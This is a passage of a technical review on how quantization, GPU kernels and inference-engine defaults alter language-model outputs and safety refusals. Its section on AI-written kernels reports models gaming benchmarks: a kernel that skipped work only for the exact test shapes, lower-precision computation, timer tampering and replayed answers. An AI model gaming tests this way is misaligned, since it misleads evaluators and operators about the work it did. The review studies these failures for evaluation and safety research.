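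Some 8-bit methods add another source of instability. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied LLM.int8(), which rounds the intermediate results (activations) as well as the weights. They ran 520 harmful requests through SmolLM2-1.7B in two different orders, which changed the requests that shared a batch. Changing the order changed one refusal label with the 16-bit model and 35 with the 8-bit model. The overall effect of quantization was still stable, since the 8-bit model refused 9.2 points more often than the 16-bit model in one order and 10.0 points more often in the other. In a related test on multiple-choice questions, the dependence on the batch disappeared when Abbas and colleagues kept the activations in 16 bits. Rounding activations apparently makes tiny batching differences big enough to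 change an answer.

The scorer can also create an effect. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that a detector catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. Then

measured refusal rate = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

If s is 0.8 and c is 0.9 for both builds, a true fall of 10 points in the refusal rate is measured as 7, which understates the damage but gets the direction right. If the true rate instead stays at 60%, but the quantized model words its refusals differently and s drops to 0.7, the measured rate falls from 52% to 46% even though the model refuses as often as before.

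Abbas and colleagues checked this on eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Two people labelled 100 replies, deliberately chosen to include known problem cases. On the harmful requests, a simple keyword detector caught only a third of the refusals, partly because one model family used a form of apostrophe that was not on the keyword list. With a corrected detector, 4-bit quantization seemed to reduce refusals by 4.7 percentage points. After adjustment to match the human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The adjustment assumes that the detectors make the same kinds of mistakes on the quantized and unquantized models, which 100 labels can't confirm.

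The models behind these averages differed widely. Under the corrected detector, four of the eight refused significantly less often at 4 bits, by up to 18.5 points, and none refused significantly more often. Changes in refusals of harmless requests ranged from a rise of 22 points in one Qwen model to a fall of 15 in another.

### Two opposite shifts, and a test of their cause

Kaya then used the paired method on 4-bit builds in two settings. The first was the forced start described above. In the second, the model began its own reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

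With a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% before quantization. Of the 101 prompts whose label changed, 68 went from harmless to harmful and 33 went from harmful to harmless. With jailbreaks, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original, with 34.8% of prompts compared with 45.0%. Labels changed towards refusal on 54 prompts and towards compliance on 13, an imbalance that would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

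Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that Kaya had taken from a set written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

Such shifts might occur because refusal is fragile, so that any disturbance of this size would push a given model the same way, or they might depend on exactly which weights go up and which go down. To distinguish these explanations, Kaya built models with artificial errors. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the 4-bit model has weights W + E. Kaya made versions with half the error, twice the error and the error reversed (W − E). Six more versions had random errors the same size as E, three made by shuffling the real errors within their groups and three from random noise.

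| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: change in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks: change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Rounding error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ build | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M build | −1.2 | +2.5 |

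The results favour the second explanation. The effect grew with the error, the estimated effect changed sign when the error did, and random errors had an average effect close to zero. The reversed versions weren't significantly different from the originals by themselves, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit builds.

Individual random errors still moved Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and all three of its shuffled versions lowered it. Six random draws per model give only a rough idea of the range. But if the pattern holds, a 4-bit build is like one draw from a wide distribution, and nobody can predict from the number of bits whether compliance will rise or fall.

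Audits disagree about how quantization affects refusal. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate fell 23 points under AWQ and 21 under GPTQ. In Kaya's tests on the same model, AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ made it comply 5.2 points less often. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because Kadadekar used direct harmful requests, Kaya used jailbreaks, and the scorers differed. Differences between the AWQ and GPTQ files could also help explain the disagreement. The files probably did differ, since Kaya made them with mlx-lm, using mlx-lm's own calibration text.

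Kaya and Kadadekar do agree on Q4_K_M. Kaya saw no significant shift in either of the two cases tested, and in Kadadekar's tests judged refusals changed by no more than 2.7 points. Q4_K_M is therefore a sensible first choice for small models, although nobody has explained why it does better, and Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks.

Kaya was the only human annotator in the study, and the size of the Qwen effect depends heavily on who labelled the replies. It is 19.4 points with Kaya's labels (confidence interval 6 to 33) and 6.2 with the judge's. Kaya and the judge disagreed mostly about replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply.

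### No method is safest for every model

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) used 1,067 difficult safety questions to compare quantization methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an aligned model, and Mistral 7B, which they describe as unaligned. At 4 bits, QUIK left Llama's share of safe answers unchanged at 93%, while AWQ lowered it to 90%. QUIK did worse on Mistral, lowering the share from 85% to 76%, while AWQ lowered it only to 83%. The audit later grew to 66 quantized variants, and according to Kaya's summary, no method was consistently the safest.

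Five linguists also labelled answers from four versions of Llama. Unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5% under a 2-bit method, but so did gibberish and repetition, from 0.7% to 6.3%. At very low precision the model partly breaks down, which makes safety scores hard to interpret.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports the same problem with Qwen3-1.7B. After simple 4-bit quantization, the model appeared to fulfil 78% of unsafe requests, up from 57%. But 42% of its replies were repetitive loops, up from 3%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. When asked for an insult, it rambled about whether it was "insinuating" anyone. The judge's figures probably overstate how dangerous such a model is.

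The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, so its results are easier to interpret. At 4 bits it went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7% originally, while its score for following explicit instructions fell by only 1 point. It also fulfilled 19.0% of unsafe requests, up from 14.7%. Each test had 300 prompts. If the two versions are treated as independent samples, the rise in deception is about 2.7 standard errors and is probably real, while the rise in unsafe compliance is only 1.4 and could easily be chance. Under AWQ, unsafe compliance fell by 3.7 points.

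Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that results on deception worsened more because its test cases are subtler and often morally grey. If that is right, a test of only blatantly harmful requests could miss the behaviour that changes most. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from one model and one test of each kind.

### Does a good quality score show that safety survived?

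The nine hidden-danger cases already settle this for the quality measures that Kadadekar used. Kadadekar's results also give no support to the weaker claim that quality and safety usually fall together, which would make a good quality score at least reassuring. For each model, Kadadekar correlated quality measures with safety measures across formats. All 36 pairs of measures correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, though each correlation rests on only a few formats.

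Kaya's half-error version of Llama is a cleaner counterexample. Its probabilities for harmless text differed from the original's by only 0.005 nats per token, which is probably too small a difference for a standard quality check to detect, but it was 5.8 points less compliant with jailbreaks. Conversely, the MXFP4 format did the most damage to Qwen2.5-3B's predictions of harmless text but left its forced-start behaviour unchanged.

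Quality scores can themselves be unreliable. Abbas and colleagues used 2,000 questions to test whether SmolLM2-1.7B could tell a correct answer from an invented one. 4-bit quantization raised the model's accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored each answer separately, but lowered it by 13.6 points when they asked the model to choose between options labelled A and B. Quantization had changed the model's preference for the first or second option, and the A/B test partly measured that preference instead of knowledge.

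Researchers have also looked for warning signs inside the model. In many models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the space of internal activations. Kadadekar found that this direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had largely stopped refusing. Kaya found that rounding shifted both models the expected way along this direction, but so did changes that had no effect on behaviour. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads which words a model is internally ready to produce just before it replies, and compares dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound alarming. The method can distinguish a model that no longer detects danger from one that detects it and complies anyway. This is useful for diagnosis, but a model of the second kind would pass a test that only checked whether it detects danger.

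Quick behavioural checks look more promising. Kadadekar built an index from changes in how refusals begin, since models that lose their refusals also tend to lose their stock opening phrases. The index flagged all nine hidden-danger cases and one borderline case, and cleared about half of the builds. But Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using the same builds, so the index may do worse on new ones.

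### Larger models and open-ended bias

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 billion weights or fewer. Kadadekar's largest models had 7 billion, Kaya's had 3 to 4 billion, and those of Abbas and colleagues had fewer than 2 billion. Many commercial services run far larger models. These may be more robust, since one study that Kaya cites found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

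Ferrara's tests of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B provide the best recent evidence on larger models. The first version of the paper reported that compressed Qwen passed the standard safety tests but produced unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers, and the August article based its policy recommendations on this result. But under the independent judge, the rate was 24% at 5.2 bits per weight and 27% at both 2.8 and 1.1. Because the rate barely changed with compression, it is weak evidence that compression caused the stereotypes.

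A revised version of the paper compares each build with its full-precision original and reaches a different conclusion. One of its tests asks the model to continue an article with a prejudiced opening. The original models usually rebut the stereotype by correcting it or declining to continue. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the rebuttal rate stayed between 1.1 points below and 4.4 points above the original's. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every build. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

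Instead of rebutting the stereotype, Qwen's two most compressed builds just repeated the opening in a quarter to a half of their answers. Gemma at 2.2 bits endorsed the stereotype in 45% of answers, up from 28%, although a second AI judge found a rise of only 5 points instead of 17. The clearest increase was in Bonsai-27B, which its developer trained from Qwen to work with 1-bit weights. It endorsed the stereotype in 28% of answers, compared with 8% for the original Qwen, and both judges found a large rise. Bonsai-27B still refused 98.8% of harmful requests, so a refusal test would not have revealed the problem, but its score on a multiple-choice bias test fell by 7.7 points.

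Letting the model reason before answering helped Qwen but not Gemma. On a separate set of open-ended requests in eight languages, reasoning first cut Qwen's rate of endorsing stereotypes by 9.5 to 15.1 points and Gemma's by at most 1.8.

The refusal results are reassuring down to low precision. Qwen refused 98% to 100% of harmful requests at every precision tested, and Gemma lost 5.7 points at 2.2 bits. An earlier study reviewed by Kharinaev and colleagues, which included a model with 72 billion weights, found that quantization left social bias in multiple-choice questions mostly unchanged, but that truthfulness dropped considerably at 2 bits with GPTQ. So the large refusal losses seen in some small 4-bit models may not be typical of larger ones. But Ferrara used direct requests and one family of quantizers, and did not try the jailbreaks or forced starts that revealed the shifts Kaya found.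 None of the refusal figures in this section comes from a model with more than 31 billion weights.

### Repairing a quantized model

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins by measuring how much quantization damages safety in two 7-billion-weight models. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.3% of harmful requests. When it was quantized with any of three 4-bit methods that also train the model on example conversations, it answered between 17% and 42%, even though the examples were harmless. With ten harmful examples instead, it answered between 71% and 85%.

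These figures don't isolate the effect of rounding. The 8-bit versions were nearly as bad, at 15% to 42% with harmless examples, which suggests that the extra training did much of the damage. AWQ involves no such training, and its 42% partly reflects how it was tested. Chen and colleagues used random sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals, and with those settings the unquantized model already answered about 30%. A fair estimate of AWQ's effect is therefore a rise of 12 or 13 points. Whoever picks the examples for a training-based quantizer can undo a model's safety training, on purpose or by accident.

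To repair a quantized model, Q-resafe first uses the original model to build a set of preferred and rejected replies to safety-related prompts. It then trains the quantized model to favour the preferred replies, using direct preference optimization, a standard alignment technique. It changes only the weights that matter most for safety, to avoid harming other abilities. Chen and colleagues report that this restores safety to the level of the original model with little loss of usefulness.

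*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes a method that, during quantization, protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. Its tests include harmful requests in Korean and Arabic, which is valuable because, according to Ferrara, the same paper found the worst damage outside English. Le's method in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* applies to quantized models fine-tuned with small add-on matrices, and projects the fine-tuning changes back towards directions associated with safe behaviour.

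Q-resafe has good results on the kind of test it was designed for, but training a model to refuse again may not restore subtler behaviour, such as correcting a stereotype or declining to deceive. It may also make the model refuse too much. Since a repair changes the quantized weights, the repaired build needs its own paired comparison with the original, on both harmless and harmful requests. When there is enough memory, using 8 bits avoids most of the problem. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds showed a statistically significant change in its rate of harmful replies after correction for multiple tests. However, Abbas and colleagues found one clear 8-bit shift, towards more refusals in SmolLM2-1.7B, so 8-bit builds still need a check.

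## Errors in GPU kernels and compilers

Kernels can contain ordinary programming mistakes as well as rounding errors, and the usual tests cannot always tell the two apart.

### Why developers keep rewriting kernels

A language model needs only a few dozen basic operations, and PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, already has a working kernel for almost all of them. Vu and Tan (2026) explain in *RACER* that developers have only one reason to write another, which is to make the operation faster or cheaper to run. Developers write new versions for each generation of GPU, for each number format, and for prefill and decode. The engines vLLM and SGLang each have their own kernel for the same normalization step.

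Much of the extra speed comes from fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel. A GPU often spends longer moving numbers to and from its main memory than doing arithmetic on them. GELU, a function used in many feed-forward networks, can take seven separate PyTorch kernels, each reading from and writing to memory. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which a fused kernel did all the steps in one pass and was 8.5 times faster.

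Compilers do similar rewriting automatically. They also divide long sums between threads and replace functions such as logarithms with long sequences of simpler arithmetic. According to *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), both machine learning compilers and people who write kernels by hand treat values as real numbers when they optimise. A mathematically valid optimisation can therefore change the rounded result, as fused attention did in Wu and Xu's BF16 test. Later sections cover a compiler bug that disrupted top-k sampling on Google's AI chips, and models with hidden behaviour that compilation activates.

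### How a wrong kernel passes its test

To test a kernel, developers usually run it and a trusted reference on the same random inputs and compare the outputs number by number. A common rule accepts the kernel if every output satisfies

|new − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

where a is an absolute tolerance and r a relative one. Zhang and colleagues set both to 0.001 for FP32 and 0.01 for BF16. If the reference value is 2, the FP32 rule allows an error of 0.003.

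A loose tolerance lets real mistakes through, but a strict one rejects correct kernels that add numbers in a different order. When Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance to 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that one AI model solved fell from 99% to 83%, mainly because of kernels that compute very long sums.

Some mistakes pass at any tolerance. Suppose a kernel should add up a list of numbers. It reads them in blocks of 32, ignores any left over, and adds them one at a time to a running total in BF16. A developer tests it on random lists of 64 zeros and ones, and every total is exactly right. The kernel is still wrong in at least three situations:

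- **Unusual length:** for 70 ones it returns 64, because it ignores the last six.
- **Long input:** for 1,024 ones it returns 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 in BF16.
- **Large value:** for the number 300 followed by 63 ones it returns 300 instead of 363, because each added 1 rounds away.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a normalization kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The kernel computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is algebraically correct, but it can lose precision when the two terms are large and nearly equal. For the list 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, the variance is about 0.67, but FP32 arithmetic gives zero because FP32 can represent only multiples of 8 near 100 million. On the standard test inputs, which were between 0 and 1, the kernel's error was below 0.0001. When the researchers tripled the inputs, the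 error rose to 0.236.

### Bugs in published kernels

Vu and Tan examined 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects, using a tool that compares the formulas two kernels compute. They found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Maintainers or independent contributors have so far confirmed 41 of those 76.

| Why ordinary tests miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs rarely include the value that triggers it | 7 | A function that should turn an input of exactly 0.5 into zero leaves it unchanged |
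| The test never varies something that affects the result | 11 | A kernel adds its total to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero |
| The test doesn't check memory outside the output | 6 | A kernel writes 4,096 numbers when the output has room for 64 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | A kernel adds a small constant that it should subtract |
| Other reasons, such as untested settings or thread timing | 52 | A kernel that encodes token positions pairs up the wrong numbers |

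Vu and Tan estimate that ordinary testing could catch 47 of the 82 bugs if the tester used the right settings and tried every possible input. The other 35 need a different kind of check.

The bugs were also unevenly spread across libraries. FlagGems had 25, another library had 11, and vLLM had two, both already known. Vu and Tan did not measure how any of the bugs affected a model's answers. Pairing the wrong position numbers would probably damage the output enough for someone to notice, but an error within the tolerance could go unnoticed for much longer.

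### Two INT8 kernels that never agree

Even two kernels that pass their tests can produce different replies. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, studied INT8 inference, in which the engine stores both weights and activations as 8-bit whole numbers. For each output, the kernel multiplies pairs of these integers, adds up the products, and converts the total back to an ordinary number:

output = (sum of products) × activation scale × weight scale, rounded to BF16

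vLLM has two kernels for this job. One uses CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of kernel components, and the other uses Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels. Chen ran Qwen3-1.7B with each kernel, keeping the GPU, engine, prompts and greedy decoding the same. In a check with eight prompts, each kernel reproduced its own replies exactly after a restart. But in a larger run with 64 prompts and replies of 256 tokens, the two kernels did not produce a single identical reply.

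The disagreement has to come from the scaling and rounding after the sum, because integer addition is exact in any order unless the total overflows. A 32-bit integer has room for over 130,000 of these products, far more than any layer in the model adds up. A kernel can multiply the total by one scale and then the other, or multiply the scales together first. If a computer kept two significant digits, 17 × 0.13 would round to 2.2, and multiplying by 0.29 would give 0.64. Multiplying 0.13 × 0.29 first would give 0.038, and then 17 × 0.038 would give 0.65.

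Chen confirmed this by feeding both kernels identical inputs from every layer. Their outputs differed in 188 of the 196 layers, but only for about five numbers in a million, and never by more than the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. Chen then replaced the scales with powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it normally causes no rounding. With these scales, the outputs matched exactly in all 196 layers, and so did the replies to all eight prompts in an end-to-end test.

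These rare differences changed the top-scoring token at 4.7% of positions, even when both versions read the same preceding text. As with batching, the changes were concentrated where the margin was small. They affected 34% of positions in the lowest tenth of margins and none with a margin above about 9.

Outputs can differ more between FP8 kernels than between INT8 kernels because FP8 kernels also round while summing. In a separate comparison of two FP8 kernels, the share of outputs that differed rose from 8% to 53% as the sums grew from 512 terms to 32,768. For INT8, the share stayed below 0.0008%.

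### What a tolerance cannot detect

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) tested whether seven checks from the earlier paper could catch faulty kernels. Chen injected five kinds of scaling and rounding fault, such as rounding twice or always rounding towards zero. The checks never caught four of the five, even when the fault applied to every output. Each fault moved an output by at most one BF16 spacing. Correct kernels can differ by that much too, so a tolerance strict enough to catch these faults would also reject correct kernels. Chen therefore withdrew the earlier paper's suggestion that the checks could show that two kernels are interchangeable.

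With power-of-two scales, correct kernels should agree exactly, so the test no longer needs a tolerance. Some of the faults have no effect with these scales. Rounding towards zero can still change outputs, and the exact comparison caught it every time it did. Chen also made new quantized versions of three Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion weights, using power-of-two scales. For each model, the two kernels gave identical replies to all eight test prompts. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

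A tolerance test can show that two kernels' outputs are close, but the model's replies may still differ, and a kernel may still contain a rounding mistake. Chen's experiments covered one type of GPU, one model family and one pair of INT8 kernels, and did not measure refusals or whether the differing replies were worse.

### Kernels written by AI

KernelBench, a benchmark introduced in 2025, tests whether AI models can write faster kernels for 250 PyTorch problems. It scores the kernels on speed and on whether their outputs match the reference. A model can therefore raise its score by writing a better kernel or by exploiting the test.

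Early versions of KernelBench's test were easy to cheat. According to *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, the test program ran the reference implementation first and then let the new kernel reuse the same memory for its output. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest of the correct answer was still in memory. Kernels from Sakana AI's 2025 system, the AI CUDA Engineer, also exploited the test. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 ways to cheat on KernelBench from public reports, including a post-mortem on Sakana AI's system.

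Incorrect kernels can also pass tests without any cheating. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that KernelBench overestimated the correctness of generated kernels by 31%. This figure comes from an audit in which an AI model looked for flaws in the kernels and wrote tests to expose them, which people then checked.

Zhang and colleagues found a particularly clear exploit by GPT-5.5. The task was to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the test inputs were all positive. If the input had the exact dimensions used in the test, GPT-5.5's kernel returned it unchanged, which made the kernel appear 374 times faster than PyTorch. For any other dimensions it ran a real ReLU kernel, so testing more shapes would not have exposed the shortcut, but reversing the sign of the inputs did.

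Other incorrect kernels passed the added tests. One, written by Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, paired predictions with the wrong targets and then averaged the errors over about a billion entries. Because the test data were random, the average was almost the same as the correct one.

Such cases became rare once the tests improved. Two AI judges examined the 453 kernels that still passed and beat PyTorch, and after a manual review the researchers counted four that exploited the test. Stricter evaluation cut the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, mostly because the researchers turned on a standard PyTorch speed setting that the original comparison had left off. But AI-written kernels can be useful: in BF16, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on average. The models in this study also had no chance to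 test and revise their kernels, which agents now routinely do.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 14.5% of the kernels that AI agents submitted for exploiting the test. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, was to compute in a less precise format than the task required and convert the result back. Other kernels tampered with the timer or replayed saved answers. Of these exploits, reduced precision matters most for safety evaluations, because the kernel can pass a tolerance test and then run in a service whose operator believes it uses a more precise format.

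Some newer benchmarks test the whole system. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each generated kernel in a real serving framework and measures the model's accuracy and response time. This can expose faults that depend on how the framework calls the kernel, but it still covers only a sample of inputs.

### Proving that two kernels compute the same function

Equivalence checking uses a proof instead of samples. Driscoll and colleagues built VOLTA, a checker that runs both kernels on symbols such as x₁ and x₂ instead of numbers. Each output becomes a formula, and VOLTA tries to prove that the two kernels' formulas are equal for all real inputs. With two inputs, a simple softmax kernel computes

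e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂)

A fused kernel first subtracts the larger input, M:

e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so the kernels are equivalent.

VOLTA also looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without a fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. A kernel with a race may give the right answer thousands of times and then fail when the timing changes. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if VOLTA finds no race or deadlock under one order of threads, every other order gives the same result. They also proved that comparing coefficients is always enough to decide whether two formulas are equal, if the formulas are built from polynomials and exponentials of polynomials.

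VOLTA verified kernels for sums, matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, including some written by AI and some generated by a compiler. It found races in three of the seven kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. It also found that an AI-written convolution kernel read past the end of an array, which caused no visible error on current GPUs.

Each of VOLTA's proofs covers only one set of tensor sizes. VOLTA compares only one block of threads from each kernel and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way. It excludes some asynchronous code, operations whose steps depend on the data (such as top-k), and square roots, which normalization requires.

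VOLTA's main limitation is that it treats every value as an exact real number and ignores conversions between formats. It would therefore miss the BF16 running total in the summing example and the weakness in GPT-5.5's variance formula. It would also miss a difference between the two softmax kernels. If x₁ is 100, e^x₁ is too large for FP32, so the simple kernel returns an error value, while the fused kernel works normally. Driscoll and colleagues chose real arithmetic because a checker that required identical floating-point results would reject many good optimisations.

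Vu and Tan's tool, RACER, also assumes exact arithmetic but handles more kinds of kernel. It proved 1,698 of the 2,408 kernels equivalent to a reference for at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them. It could not run 499 others. VOLTA detected only 9 of the 82 bugs, often because it didn't support the kernel's instructions. The comparison favours RACER because Vu and Tan found all 82 bugs while using it.

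In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step and rejects any proof with an error. They verified nine of ten kernels sampled from open-source serving frameworks and found a data race in the tenth. The proofs still assume that a hand-written description of how the GPU works is correct, and they again ignore rounding. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) addresses rounding by reasoning directly about floating-point values.

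VOLTA and RACER analyse PTX, the lowest-level GPU code NVIDIA documents. NVIDIA's software then translates PTX into the instructions the chip runs, so neither checker would detect an error in that translation.

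## Defaults and bugs in serving frameworks and sampling code

Kernel checks, including proofs, cover only the arithmetic. The rest of an engine is code that builds the prompt, picks tokens, stops generation and extracts tool calls from the reply. An unexpected setting or a bug in this code can change answers much more than rounding usually does.

### Five engines and a reference

Pape and colleagues ran the same models on five popular engines and compared the results with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They tried to keep everything else the same, so every engine loaded the same weights in FP16 on one type of GPU and processed one prompt at a time with greedy decoding. They also applied the chat template themselves and sent each engine the finished text, so that an engine's own template could not affect the result. They averaged every score over 12 random seeds.

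The five models had between 4 and 30 billion weights. The four benchmarks tested school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), factual knowledge and programming. These are the GSM8K scores of three of the models:

| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 84.2% | 90.5% |
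| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 74.3% | 90.8% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 84.2% | 90.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 83.9% | 90.5% |

The DeepSeek model scored 16.6 points lower on Ollama than on the reference, the largest gap in the study. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst engines were less than 6 points apart. No engine was best overall, and changing the engine almost never changed which model came out ahead.

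The scores understate how often individual answers changed. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama's final answer differed from the reference on 27% of GSM8K questions, and its GPQA replies were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average. The gaps on GSM8K remained when the researchers sampled at temperature 0.7 or used a different GPU type.

### An extra start token and a default penalty

Pape and colleagues traced much of the largest gaps to two settings that most users would never see.

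The first is an extra start-of-text token, which Ollama added even though the researchers had used its "raw" option to send text without further formatting. LMDeploy did the same with DeepSeek. Removing the extra token raised Llama's GSM8K score on Ollama from 74.3% to 82.6% and DeepSeek's from 61.9% to 69.2%. On LMDeploy, it raised DeepSeek's score from 73.5% to 78.2%, which closed nearly the whole gap. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use a start token.

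The second setting is the repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared to make repetitive loops less likely. The usual version divides positive logits by the penalty and multiplies negative ones by it. Ollama's default was 1.1. For example, if the correct next token in a calculation is "7", with a logit of 20, and "8" has a logit of 19, but only "7" has appeared recently, a penalty of 1.1 lowers the logit for "7" to about 18.2, and greedy decoding writes "8". Even at temperature zero, then, the engine may not pick the token to which the model gave the highest logit. The penalty changes this logit by about 1.8. When Wu and Xu switched engines in BF16, the largest change on a typical prompt was only about 0.28.

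When Pape and colleagues turned off the repetition penalty, DeepSeek's GSM8K score on Ollama rose from 61.9% to 73.5%. The penalty probably lowered the score so much because working through a mathematics problem means repeating the same numbers many times. Llama's score rose by only 1.7 points, and Qwen3 4B's stayed the same.

For DeepSeek, the gains from the two corrections add up to 19 points, more than the original gap of 16.6. The effects may overlap, and the researchers never applied both corrections together, so the gap that would remain is unknown.

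### The smaller numerical differences

Other differences come from how engines save time. Turning off prefix caching, the reuse of stored results for the start of a prompt, changed GSM8K scores by about 1 point at most. The largest change on GPQA was 3.5 points, for DeepSeek on Ollama, which is a net change of only seven answers out of 198. Some engines also record GPU work and replay it. Turning this off changed GPQA scores by up to 1.5 points, or three answers.

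Ties between tokens can also make output vary between runs. FP16 can represent only multiples of 1/64 between 16 and 32, so two tokens can easily have the same logit. PyTorch always picks the one with the lower token ID. LMDeploy used a parallel top-k kernel with k set to 1, and its choice depended on the timing of GPU threads. Horace He found that the forward pass usually has no such races, but this one is in the sampler.

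When Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy's rule for breaking ties between tokens to match PyTorch's, DeepSeek's GPQA score fell by 3.5 points, while the other scores they checked moved by half a point or less. The drop doesn't mean the new rule is worse, since the model rated the tied tokens equally. In general, these numerical changes raised some benchmark scores and lowered others, with no consistent pattern. Some individual answers changed even where the benchmark score stayed the same.

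### Jailbreaks on different engines

The team also tested two models on JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently, and the attacks succeeded 2% of the time on vLLM. Against the DeepSeek model, they succeeded about 52% of the time on vLLM, and the success rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between the best and worst engines.

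A difference of 8.9 points is large enough to change the conclusion of a safety evaluation, but its cause is unclear. Pape and colleagues investigated causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, where the start token and the penalty had the largest effects, so those two are plausible causes here. The finding also comes from a single model, on which about half of the attacks already succeeded. Such a model probably has many prompts on which a small disturbance can change the outcome, and Llama's results suggest that a more robust model would vary less.

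### Do correctable settings count?

The 16.6-point figure arguably measures a configuration mistake, since anyone can set the penalty to 1.0 and remove the extra token, and the remaining differences are mostly small. Pape and colleagues agree that the largest gaps can be corrected, but say that researchers are largely unaware of the settings that cause them. Their survey also found that researchers rarely report which engine they used, so readers can't check for the problem.

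Their own experiment is good evidence for this reply. They fixed the temperature, applied the template themselves and asked for raw text, but Ollama still added a token. A less careful user would be unlikely to notice.

The objection does show that 16.6 points is a poor estimate of how much engines must differ. The figure better indicates what can go wrong when someone moves a model to a new engine and trusts the defaults. That risk usually matters more for safety, because users get the settings the operator chose.

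### Bugs that users reported

Defaults like these work as their developers intended, but inference engines also have bugs. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They collected closed bug reports from the projects' GitHub pages up to December 2024, took a random sample for each engine, and removed reports that were not real engine bugs. Two researchers then classified each bug by symptom and cause, and a third settled disagreements.

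| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| A feature fails while the engine keeps running | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 | 6% |
| Engine stops responding | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

A few bugs had more than one symptom. Unexpected output was more common among bugs that appeared while the engine was loading or serving a model, at 18%.

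In 102 cases, the generated text was wrong. Users saw garbled characters (37 cases), meaningless text (20), different answers from set-ups that should have produced the same one (17), replies of abnormal length (15) or endless repetition (13).

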